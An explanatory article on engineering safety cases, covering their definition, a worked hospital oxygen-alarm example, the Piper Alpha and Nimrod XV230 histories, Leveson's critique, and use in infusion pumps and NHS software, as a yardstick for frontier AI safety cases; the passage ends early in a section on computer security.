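# Safety engineers' objections to frontier AI "safety cases", and the replies

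## What a safety case is and what safety engineers expect in one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Operators and manufacturers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, usually because a regulator or customer requires one before the system can run. Since 2024, AI companies and AI governance researchers have applied the term to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or beyond the capability of today's most advanced systems. Some safety engineers object that the resulting documents leave out most of what they expect in a safety case.

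The usual definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure in the Ministry of Defence's online safety manual, reproduces it. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it covers a given application in a given environment, so it cannot show that a machine is safe in general. The safety case is the whole body of argument and evidence. The document that people circulate and sign is the safety case report, which summarises the case at one date. Engineers use the term "assurance case" for the same form of argument applied to any property, such as security.

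An invented example can help explain the other terms. A hospital makes its own oxygen in a plant that runs on mains electricity, and pipes it to a ward of twenty beds. A box on the wall measures the pressure in the pipe. When the pressure falls too low, the box sounds an alarm, and the nurses switch the patients who need oxygen to portable cylinders.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the terms as safety engineers use them. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an alarm in the hospital that has failed without anyone noticing. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as a fall in oxygen pressure while the alarm is not working. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the hospital has taken its precautions. The duty holder is the person or body responsible for the risk,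 who must either accept what remains or spend more on reducing it.

### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

According to Rushby (2015), *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. The idea spread as the philosophy behind British safety law changed. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and the new Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, drafted rules that would have required hazardous sites to produce something close to a safety case. Before the rules took effect,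 a plant at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin, and the European Community adopted a version of the British scheme.

None of this applied to offshore oil. *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) describes how inspectors enforced one rigid set of rules on every North Sea installation. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha production platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his November 1990 report made 106 recommendations, by Barrell's (1992) count. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992 and took effect in May 1993.

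Under the regulations, an operator had to submit a safety case for each installation to HSE. The case had to show that the operator managed safety adequately and had reduced, or would reduce, the risks from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995, it was unlawful to run an installation whose case HSE had not accepted. This shifted the burden from inspectors, who had to find a breach under the old rules, to operators, who had to make an argument that satisfied HSE.

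Rushby reports that notifiable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. It is hard to tell how much of that fall was due to safety cases. Researchers surveyed managers at 21 companies for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve credited the Cullen report. Managers generally liked the idea of a safety case but widely disliked the paperwork. Compliance was expected to cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Buhl, Sett and colleagues favour bringing the method to AI, but in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) they concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works in any industry, although most practitioners believe it does.

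### Making the case

Work on a safety case should start before there is anything to test. The Ministry of Defence procedure starts it at the concept stage, when engineers can still change the design cheaply in response to what they find. The steps below overlap, and engineers revisit them as they learn more.

Someone first has to decide what the system includes. In the hospital example, it has to include the nurses, the cylinders and the ward's routines as well as the box on the wall, because the alarm saves patients only if nurses hear it and use the cylinders. Testing the box alone is tempting because the manufacturer can do it on a bench, but it would leave out the rest of that system. The operating context has to include the number of beds, the staffing at night and the electricity supply. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, count a boundary drawn around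 "just 'equipment'" among the causes of failure in complex systems. They hold that safety makes sense only in relation to an environment, since that is where the hazards are. For the same reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft.

The next step is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the system could cause harm in that setting. Methods range from structured brainstorming to formal techniques such as STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions. At the hospital, a nurse, a maintenance engineer and the designer of the box might go through a day and night on the ward. They might find that the sensor could drift, that a nurse behind a closed door might not hear the sounder, or that false alarms could be so frequent that somebody switches the box off. They record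 each hazard in a hazard log, with the measures against it, and keep the log up to date.

A bench test would not have revealed the closed door. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. The failures were in the requirements themselves and in the hazard analysis behind them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

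The engineers then estimate the risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion. Suppose the oxygen pressure fails once in two years, the box fails on average once in four years (1,460 days), and the hospital tests the box once a month. A failed box will go unnoticed for about 15 days on average, so the ward unknowingly lacks a working alarm about 1% of the time (15/1,460). Half a pressure failure a year, multiplied by 1%, gives 0.005 hazardous events a year, or one in 200 years. A rate that looks remote for one ward amounts to one event every two years in a group of hospitals with a hundred such wards.

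If the criterion is one event in 2,000 years per ward, the alarm does not meet it. Engineering alone cannot settle what the criterion should be. Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerability of risk a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. American aviation rules require the worst failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type.

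To mitigate a hazard, engineers first try to remove it. When that is impossible, as it is here, they reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. Testing the box every day cuts the average unnoticed gap from 15 days to half a day, which lowers the estimate to about one event in 6,000 years. Keeping a cylinder at each bed, where the nurses can reach it at once, makes an event less severe.

A good hazard analysis would catch a mistake in that calculation. Multiplying the two figures assumes that the pressure and the alarm fail independently, but the oxygen plant and the box both run on mains electricity, so one power cut could disable both. The hospital therefore fits a battery to the box. This creates a new hazard, because somebody could knock the plug out of the wall and nobody would notice until the battery was flat. That hazard goes into the log, with a warning light as the measure against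 it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, whose own failure the engineers must then analyse.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, a duty holder who meets a numerical criterion is still expected by law to reduce risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the meaning to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The duty holder weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and is excused from acting only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

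This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure's benefits have to justify its cost. ALARP presumes that the duty holder will adopt the measure, which can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. The larger the risk, the further the cost can exceed the benefit before the duty holder may reject the measure. HSE gives two extreme examples, with no formula for the cases between them. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not.

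The hospital would add a second sounder for the oxygen alarm in the corridor, at £300, without much discussion. A duplicate oxygen pipe to every ward, at £2 million, might well be grossly disproportionate to a risk that is already small, but the hospital would have to show this and record its reasons. Most such questions are settled without a calculation, because inspectors compare what they find with recognised good practice. For a new technology there may be little or no good practice to compare with, and HSE then expects the duty holder to follow whatever does exist, as far as it applies, and to weigh any further measure from first principles. Some risk always remains under ALARP, and HSE accepts that harm will sometimes occur even where a duty holder has met the test.

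### The argument, and two ways of drawing it

A safety case must argue from its evidence to a safety goal, so test results alone are not enough. British engineers learned this in the late 1970s, when the country was considering buying an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. Their safety cases until then had been narratives about the design, and they had no good way to fit software into them, so they began requiring the argument to be explicit. Even so, the arguments remained hard to find in the prose for years. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, whom Rushby quotes, found in 1995 that they had to annotate industrial safety cases to extract the argument, and that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader".

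Set out as a tree, the case for the oxygen alarm might begin like this:

- Claim 1: The oxygen alarm is acceptably safe on a 20-bed ward with nurses on duty day and night.
  - Context: The alarm is the model in the design file, with its battery. "Acceptably safe" means less than one hazardous event in 2,000 years per ward, and risk that is ALARP.
  - Argument: The hospital controls every hazard in the hazard log and has weighed every further measure.
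    - Claim 2: A dead alarm goes unnoticed for no more than a day.
      - Evidence: six months of signed daily test sheets; failure records for the box.
    - Claim 3: Nurses hear the alarm anywhere on the ward and get patients on to cylinders in time.
      - Evidence: sound measurements at night with the doors shut; timings from ten drills.
    - Claim 4: A power cut does not silence the alarm.
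      - Evidence: a test in which the box ran for eight hours on its battery.
    - Claim 5: Any further measure would cost grossly more than the risk justifies.
      - Evidence: the list of measures that the hospital rejected, with costs and reasons.

The labels come from Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation by the British safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. The argument explains why the claims and evidence below it are enough to support the claim above it. Adelard's definition, quoted in NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments*, makes the argument optional but recommends including it as good practice.

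Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, would draw the same tree as a diagram with different names for its parts. Under the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), claims become goals, drawn as rectangles, the argument becomes a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, and each item of evidence becomes a solution, drawn as a circle. Context has its own symbol, as do assumptions, which the author states without support. Arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and they may not form a loop. In CAE the arrows point the other way. Rushby finds the two notations much alike, though CAE puts more weight on the written justification and GSN on the overall structure. Neither notation makes an argument true, and the GSN standard says explicitly that GSN only documents what the author asserts.

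The strength of the argument remains a matter of judgement. Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, deduction counts for more than extrapolation from evidence, and both count for more than expert opinion. Evidence about the product also counts for more than evidence about the process that made it, so the battery test on the alarm counts for more than a certificate for the factory's quality system.

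One good way to test the tree is to look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if they went unanswered. For example, a nurse might sign the daily sheet without pressing the test button. Claim 2 could still be true, but the signed sheet would no longer be good evidence for it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, wants safety case writers to raise such challenges themselves each time they add a level to the argument, while the design can still change. In his example, the hazard log for an insulin pump lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, but a report on earlier pumps then describes allergic reactions to the materials. This shows that the log was incomplete, so every claim that relied on it is in doubt again.

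### Review, signature and upkeep

People who have spent two years on a system tend to find evidence that it is safe. This confirmation bias is the main reason for independent assessment, in which competent people who do not answer to the case's authors try to find flaws in the argument. Rushby's largest worry about safety cases is that a case that a company writes for one system may get no outside reader except the regulator, whereas whole communities of engineers scrutinise a published standard.

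ASEMS defines what each signature on a British military safety case report means. Someone who agrees the report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the current situation. Someone who endorses it asserts that it meets policy and good practice, and someone who authorises it releases it and accepts responsibility. For land systems, the duty holder also signs, jointly with the project's safety lead. The project remains responsible even if a regulator gives advice or approval. At the hospital, the chief executive might sign for the residual risk of one event in 6,000 years.

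Under the same procedure, a safety case may also validly conclude that the system is not safe enough, and the duty holder then decides whether anyone should use it. If a risk is still unacceptable after every practicable measure has been taken, the decision goes to senior officers, who must state in writing the circumstances in which they would accept the risk.

A safety case has to be kept up to date until the system is disposed of. If the ward adds ten beds, the hospital buys a different oxygen plant, or an incident report arrives, somebody has to check whether the argument still holds. If it doesn't, the hospital may have to take the alarm out of service. A case that nobody consults or revises becomes what engineers call paper safety, meaning documents that confirm a system is safe without having influenced its design or use. The usual example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's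 Nimrod aircraft.

### Four things to look for

Four elements of this practice make a fair yardstick for any document that carries the name:

- hazard analysis: a systematic search for how the system could cause harm in its setting;
- operating context: the stated users, uses, environment and safeguards for which the safety claim holds;
- independent assessment: review by competent people who do not answer to the authors;
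- accountable sign-off: a named person or body who accepts the residual risk, and who could have declined.

Safety engineers' expectations come from engineering practice, which varies by country and industry. Many American regulators rely on prescriptive standards instead of safety cases. DO-178C, the guidelines the FAA recognises, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software on an airliner. The developer produces evidence of having met them, but the argument that meeting them makes the software good enough is not written down. The record is still excellent. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that departed from its requirements. A system without a safety case is therefore not necessarily dangerous. British practice also varies. At the Ministry of Defence, each domain's rules determine when an independent auditor must endorse a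 report, and the ministry's procedure repeatedly mentions the auditor with the words "if appointed".

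## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that failed, and who had signed it

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. A fire then broke out in a lower fuselage bay that had no fire suppression system and that the crew could not reach. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet about eighteen months earlier.

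The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out how this had happened. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that the fuel most probably came from an overflow during refuelling. Surplus fuel left a tank through a relief valve, ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in through the joints and reached a pipe that carried air from the engines at about 400 degrees. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the British regulator's guide for people who write safety cases, it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft had broken and that the valve and the pipe were both working as designed.

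Engineers had created the danger in stages. They fitted the pipe in about 1969. In about 1979 they added an air-conditioning unit that kept the pipe hot during flight, and in about 1989 they added permanent refuelling equipment. Each component could have passed its own inspection, so somebody had to consider them together, along with how crews used them, to see the danger. Haddon-Cave thought the safety case was the best opportunity to do that.

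### Four elements, on paper

BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which was responsible for keeping the fleet airworthy, carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. On paper, the safety case had all four elements that safety engineers look for: a list of hazards, a description of the aircraft and its use, an independent adviser and the necessary signatures.

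The hazard list included the hot pipe, as Hazard H73. But the Review's executive summary records that BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", with work on them unfinished, and 30% "unclassified", with no risk rating. H73 was both. For many of these hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation of further work. The project team later rated H73 as "tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave found manifestly inadequate. Nobody had identified the route from the relief valve to the bay, although experience in service had already shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage.

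The safety case misdescribed the aircraft in important ways, and the Military Aviation Authority lists the errors in its manual as a warning to others. The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the bay, which had neither. It assumed the hot pipe was used only while the engines started, but crews used it throughout the flight for air conditioning. It counted insulation as protection, although the insulation had gaps and some of the ducting had none. It put the likelihood of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006. If the one-in-a-million figure is a rate for each aircraft, it would take about 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night to produce a leak a fortnight.

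Crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, could have corrected much of the safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a conference of nuclear engineers that none of them had helped write it and very few knew it existed. Anyone who did know would have had trouble reading it, because the only computer with full access was at a BAE site in Chadderton.

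An independent safety adviser, or assessor, checks for the customer whether the evidence supports the claims, and advises whether to accept the work. QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent somebody inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports, contrary to the regulations in force. The project team never properly appointed an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case.

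At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems presented the work as complete and ready to sign. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. The project team had not read the reports carefully and signed them off in what he later described as a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

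### "Safe anyway"

The organisations involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption had turned the safety case into a tick-box exercise, since they were only writing down a conclusion they already held.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a fleet averages one catastrophic fire every thirty years, and such fires occur at random, the chance of getting through thirty years without one is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The engineers therefore could not have used a clean record to distinguish a safe fleet from one with that level of risk. The relevant record was also shorter than thirty years, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the aircraft were ageing, and the RAF began using them much more heavily in the late 1990s. The record was not clean, either.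 The crew of an earlier Nimrod, XW666, had ditched it after a fire that nobody could suppress. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a "wake up call".

He thought that military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them at great length, partly to justify their fees, and auditors checked that the consultants had followed the process without asking whether the content was right. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector had similarly complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". In his 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, Tim Kelly of the University of York, a leading advocate of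 safety cases, had listed traps such as the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers who discover a problem too late to change the design argue that it does not matter.

On competence, Haddon-Cave mainly criticised the customer. He said that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". It had let a relatively junior person manage the task without adequate supervision, and had failed to act as an "intelligent customer", one who knows enough to question what a contractor delivers.

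The Review criticises ten people individually. Eight held posts at BAE, QinetiQ or the project team. The other two had run the Defence Logistics Organisation, the part of the ministry that supported equipment in service. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's chapter on the ministry, explains the part these two played. From 2000 the organisation had a target of cutting its output costs by 20% in five years. During the same period the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and removed a layer of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. The leader of the Nimrod project team told the Review he had felt "abandoned" when that layer went. In 1998 inspectors had warned that the fleet was short of people and needed highly attentive management, but officials dismissed the warning as crew-room comment. Haddon-Cave held that these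 pressures partly explained the failures of the people below them but did not excuse those failures.

### What the ministry changed

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered and rejected risk cases. The regulator still uses the older term and definition.

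The larger reforms concerned who answers for the risk. The Military Aviation Authority now regulates every aircraft on the military register. It is part of the Ministry of Defence but independent of the people who buy and fly the aircraft. Under its rules, each safety case has one identified owner at a time. While the ministry is acquiring an aircraft, the owner is the official accountable for the whole programme. Before the aircraft enters service, ownership passes to the duty holder, a military commander accountable for the risk to life in flying it, or to an accountable manager if a civilian company operates it. If two organisations fly the same type for different purposes, each needs its own safety case because the operating context differs.

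The duty holder must produce a safety case report before operations begin and every year after that. The regulator reviews reports at set stages, starting while the aircraft is still a proposal. It asks the owner open questions, such as which controls on a risk are weak and why the risk is still acceptable.

The regulator also looks for evidence of independent assurance, but lets the owner choose who provides it. This can be an Independent Safety Advisor or a safety team from another service, as long as commercial interests, colleagues or senior ranks do not put undue pressure on the reviewers. The rule could be stricter, given that the Nimrod project team also chose its own adviser.

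Poor safety cases persisted after these reforms. The Military Aviation Authority concedes in its manual that, all too often, a safety case is a collection of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim of safety. Its audits found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use safety cases, especially when acquiring new aircraft.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, thinks the method itself is at fault. She argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and in later work that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers can find plenty of evidence that a complex machine is safe, whether or not it is, and they pay less attention to contrary evidence because nobody has asked for it. The bias can then spread to the reviewer.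 On a safety engineers' mailing list in 2014, Andrew Rae paraphrased Leveson as saying that a safety case leads the regulator into its authors' way of thinking, when the regulator should be their adversary.

The Nimrod fits this account well, and critics of safety cases often cite it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "paperwork culture" and describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave did not go that far. He believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, and in 2017 he still called the method "invaluable". Both sides agree that the Nimrod safety case was dreadful, but they disagree about whether BAE and the ministry misused a sound method or whether the method itself makes such misuse likely.

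Accident statistics do not establish whether safety cases make an industry safer. Leveson claimed in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who reviewed the paper under the same title, called this a bold statement. Drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, so a comparison with other industries reveals little about the rules. Comparing the British offshore industry with its own past is fairer, but the fall in accidents that Rushby reported there may not be due to safety cases.

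In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), a reply to the critics, the safety engineers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Others have asked whether it is peculiar to safety cases. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, part of the mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve designs for the American aviation regulator did not suffer from it "in spades". Another contributor, who had worked on a safety case for a railway, considered the bias a natural human failing that affects every form of regulation. The Boeing 737 crashes a few years later support that view, since American regulators had approved the aircraft without requiring a safety case.

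None of this quite answers Leveson's complaint that a safety case begins with its conclusion. The better replies accept the complaint and propose changes to how engineers write and review the argument. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York, whose advice Haddon-Cave endorsed, want engineers to argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe.

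Hawkins, who wants authors to challenge their own claims as they write, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, while an undercutting challenge removes the reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. The Nimrod safety case was open to both. The fleet's repair records rebutted the claim that fuel leaks were improbable. The gaps in the insulation undercut the argument that the pipe could not ignite fuel, because the insulation was no longer a reason for confidence, even with no fire on record. Under Hawkins's method, the author can answer a challenge with counter-evidence, or change the design or the argument. To answer doubts about a document's quality, the author can show how competent people produced and checked it. For doubts about what will happen in use, the author must arrange training, audits or monitoring. Hawkins would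 also record the challenges so that later readers can see which doubts the authors considered.

This still relies on authors to doubt their own work, and people who "know" that an aircraft is safe may raise only the doubts they can answer. Hawkins therefore adds independent reviewers, who can bring evidence from elsewhere and notice unstated assumptions. So far he has demonstrated the method only on a simplified insulin pump, and he lists trials on more complex systems as future work. Kelly considers reviewing a separate skill from writing, and thinks a safety case regime depends on someone challenging the claims so that weak cases are revised.

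The remaining reply is that hazard analysis comes before the safety argument. In the sequence that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, it is the third of eight steps and the argument is the last. The analyst asks how a bay could catch fire before anyone has to argue that it will not, and so has less of a conclusion to defend. Leveson's own STPA can be used for this step, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. But the correct order does not help if the argument goes ahead regardless of what the analysis found. When BAE handed over its work with 40% of the hazards open, the right conclusion was that nobody yet knew whether the Nimrod was safe.

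### The standard for AI documents

Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases for frontier AI could also become paper safety if developers test a finished model, find nothing wrong and write up that result as the reason to release it. An AI company could also assume that a new model is "safe anyway" because its earlier models were released without incident, but it would be relying on a few years of experience at most, while the Nimrod's defenders had thirty.

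The Nimrod's history supports the engineers who ask AI companies for hazard analysis, a defined operating context, independent assessment and accountable sign-off, since a failure in each of these helped to keep XV230 flying. But it also shows that a company could supply all four in name and still have an unsafe system. The value of these safeguards depends on whether the reviewer read the underlying reports and was free to object, and whether the person who signed knew what remained unresolved.

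The fair standard for AI companies' documents is what good practice requires, though engineers cannot claim that their own profession always meets it. Poor work elsewhere does not lower that standard, and Haddon-Cave did not accept the general state of military safety cases as a defence. In the Review, he judged people by what one could reasonably have expected of them at the time, given their rank and responsibilities.

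## How medical devices, computer security and self-driving cars took up the safety case

The researchers who first proposed safety cases for frontier AI, among them Clymer and Buhl, pointed to the method's record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues accept that argument only if AI companies adopt the techniques as well as the name. A company that uses the term without doing the hazard analysis cannot cite the nuclear industry's record in its support. Health care, computer security and self-driving cars are good places to test this. Engineers in each field adapted the safety case from older industries, and all of them found it difficult.

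### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug or liquid food into a patient's body at a programmed rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, including deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) attributed many of the events to poor design and engineering, which could also cause user errors. One software fault, called "key bounce", made a pump occasionally read one press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100. Some screens left it unclear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. The problems occurred across manufacturers and types of pump, and the FDA admitted that dealing with them case by case had not worked.

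The FDA therefore asked manufacturers to submit a safety assurance case with each application to sell a new or modified pump. It published draft guidance in 2010 and the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014. As in British practice, the guidance defines the case as an argument tied to the pump's intended use and environment. But the American legal test, unlike ALARP, is whether the pump is as safe and effective as a comparable one already on sale, so a manufacturer can pass without showing that it took every reasonable precaution.

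In the guidance, FDA counts the patient, the user, the room and any network connection as part of the system. It names four broad hazards: an error in delivery, the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shocks. The manufacturer has to work out how its design could lead to each of them. FDA provides eight tables of possible causes, from motor failure to damage by pets, but expects manufacturers to treat them as examples and look for more. The manufacturer then has to show a control for every hazardous situation, with evidence that it works in the finished design. The safety case also has to cover hazards that the controls create, such as an alarm that goes off so often that nurses ignore it.

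The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. BAE Systems would have had great difficulty making that argument for the Nimrod while 40% of the hazards were still open.

FDA's guidance on pumps does not bind manufacturers, who may meet the law in another way, but in practice the agency has considerable leverage. Its reviewers check the manufacturer's safety argument against reports from pumps already in use, and it can refuse to clear a pump for sale if a factory inspection goes badly.

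The FDA thought manufacturers' early safety cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful, according to the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet in *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). Richard Chapman, the head of the FDA branch that reviewed them, also acknowledged that the work was holding up applications, the newsletter reported in *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*.

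Manufacturers and FDA disagreed about how much work a safety case took. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014) records the argument. FDA first estimated 56 hours for a safety case, or one hour for each of the 56 hazards in its draft, and later doubled that to 112. One commenter put the figure at 560 hours for an experienced team. Another had surveyed manufacturers and found an average of 12.83 months of one person's time, or about 2,050 hours at 160 hours a month. FDA kept its estimate. In its experience, most of the effort went into finding and controlling hazards, which other rules already required manufacturers to do.

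The two sides largely included different work in the cost of a safety case. A manufacturer that has already done its hazard analysis can write up the argument in a few weeks, but one that hasn't will find a safety case very expensive because it has to do the analysis first. The same would apply to an AI company that complained about the cost.

Nobody has shown that the safety cases made pumps safer. In *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, which covers 2001 to 2017, the most serious recalls peaked in 2013, with a fifth of the total, and then gradually declined. The decline began before the final guidance but after manufacturers had started to submit safety cases, so the safety cases may or may not have caused it.

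### A clinician's signature

England's National Health Service (NHS) applied the safety case to software, such as electronic patient records and programs that help doctors make decisions. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the two standards date from 2009. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risk throughout development, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use the software.

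The main change from older practice was that the manufacturer writes one safety case for the product, and every organisation that installs it writes another for its own circumstances. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the manufacturer must also tell its customers about any precautions it is leaving to them. For example, the maker of a prescribing program may rely on a pharmacist to query unusual doses. It could not know that a particular hospital has no pharmacist on duty at night, so that hospital has to find another safeguard. The standards are also narrower than most, since they cover only harm to patients, not staff.

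Both safety cases are based on a hazard log. *Clinical Safety*, a set of NHS England rules for suppliers under one of its purchasing schemes, requires the log to track each hazard from discovery through risk rating and mitigation to monitoring, with dated updates. NHS England's safety staff review these suppliers' documents before release.

The clinical safety officer oversees this work and signs the results. The officer may run workshops to find hazards, and judges whether the evidence shows that a risk is gone or acceptable. Under the standard, the officer "MUST hold a current registration with an appropriate professional body", so a software engineer who is not also a clinician cannot do the job. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 Standards Part 1* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy in the field, counts this requirement among the standards' major strengths because it gives whoever approves the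 documents "a very personal sense of jeopardy".

That jeopardy has limits. *The Clinical Safety Officer*, by the consultancy Safehand, corrects a common belief that the officer is personally accountable for clinical safety; accountability stays with the organisation's top management. The manufacturer appoints the officer, who is therefore not an independent assessor. The rule ensures that the officer is competent and has something to lose, but the officer's salary may depend on the product.

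The larger problem is that many organisations do not comply. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. The replies covered 14,747 installations of digital technology, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations gave data on safety documents, about 17% of installations had both safety cases and 70% had neither. The extent of non-compliance had not been known because nobody in the NHS monitors it centrally.

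A follow-up in August 2026, summarised by BMJ Group, looked for the reasons. It found that NHS organisations understood the standards poorly and that many added the officer's role to someone's existing job. NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, reported an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent officers, and the 2025 survey had found a mean of 107 technologies per trust. At 220 working days a year, that is less than three days a year for each technology, and the researchers suspected the true figure was lower.

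NHS England says organisations must currently "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty than Oskrochi and colleagues imply by calling them a legal requirement. It says newer legislation would let it require compliance with future versions. Its focus groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, with stronger checks, but said the standards did not adequately cover AI. NHS England's consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026.

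### When somebody wants the system to fail

Safety cases were harder to apply to computer security because safety engineers often estimate how frequently things go wrong, and an intelligent attacker can make those estimates meaningless.

For example, the estimate of one hazardous event in about 6,000 years for the oxygen alarm assumes that the pressure would fall while the alarm wasn't working only by chance. Someone who wanted to harm patients would disable the alarm first, so it would never work during an attack. If one such person reached the ward every hundred years, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of sixty. The hospital could not learn from a bench test whether to expect an attacker every hundred years or every ten.

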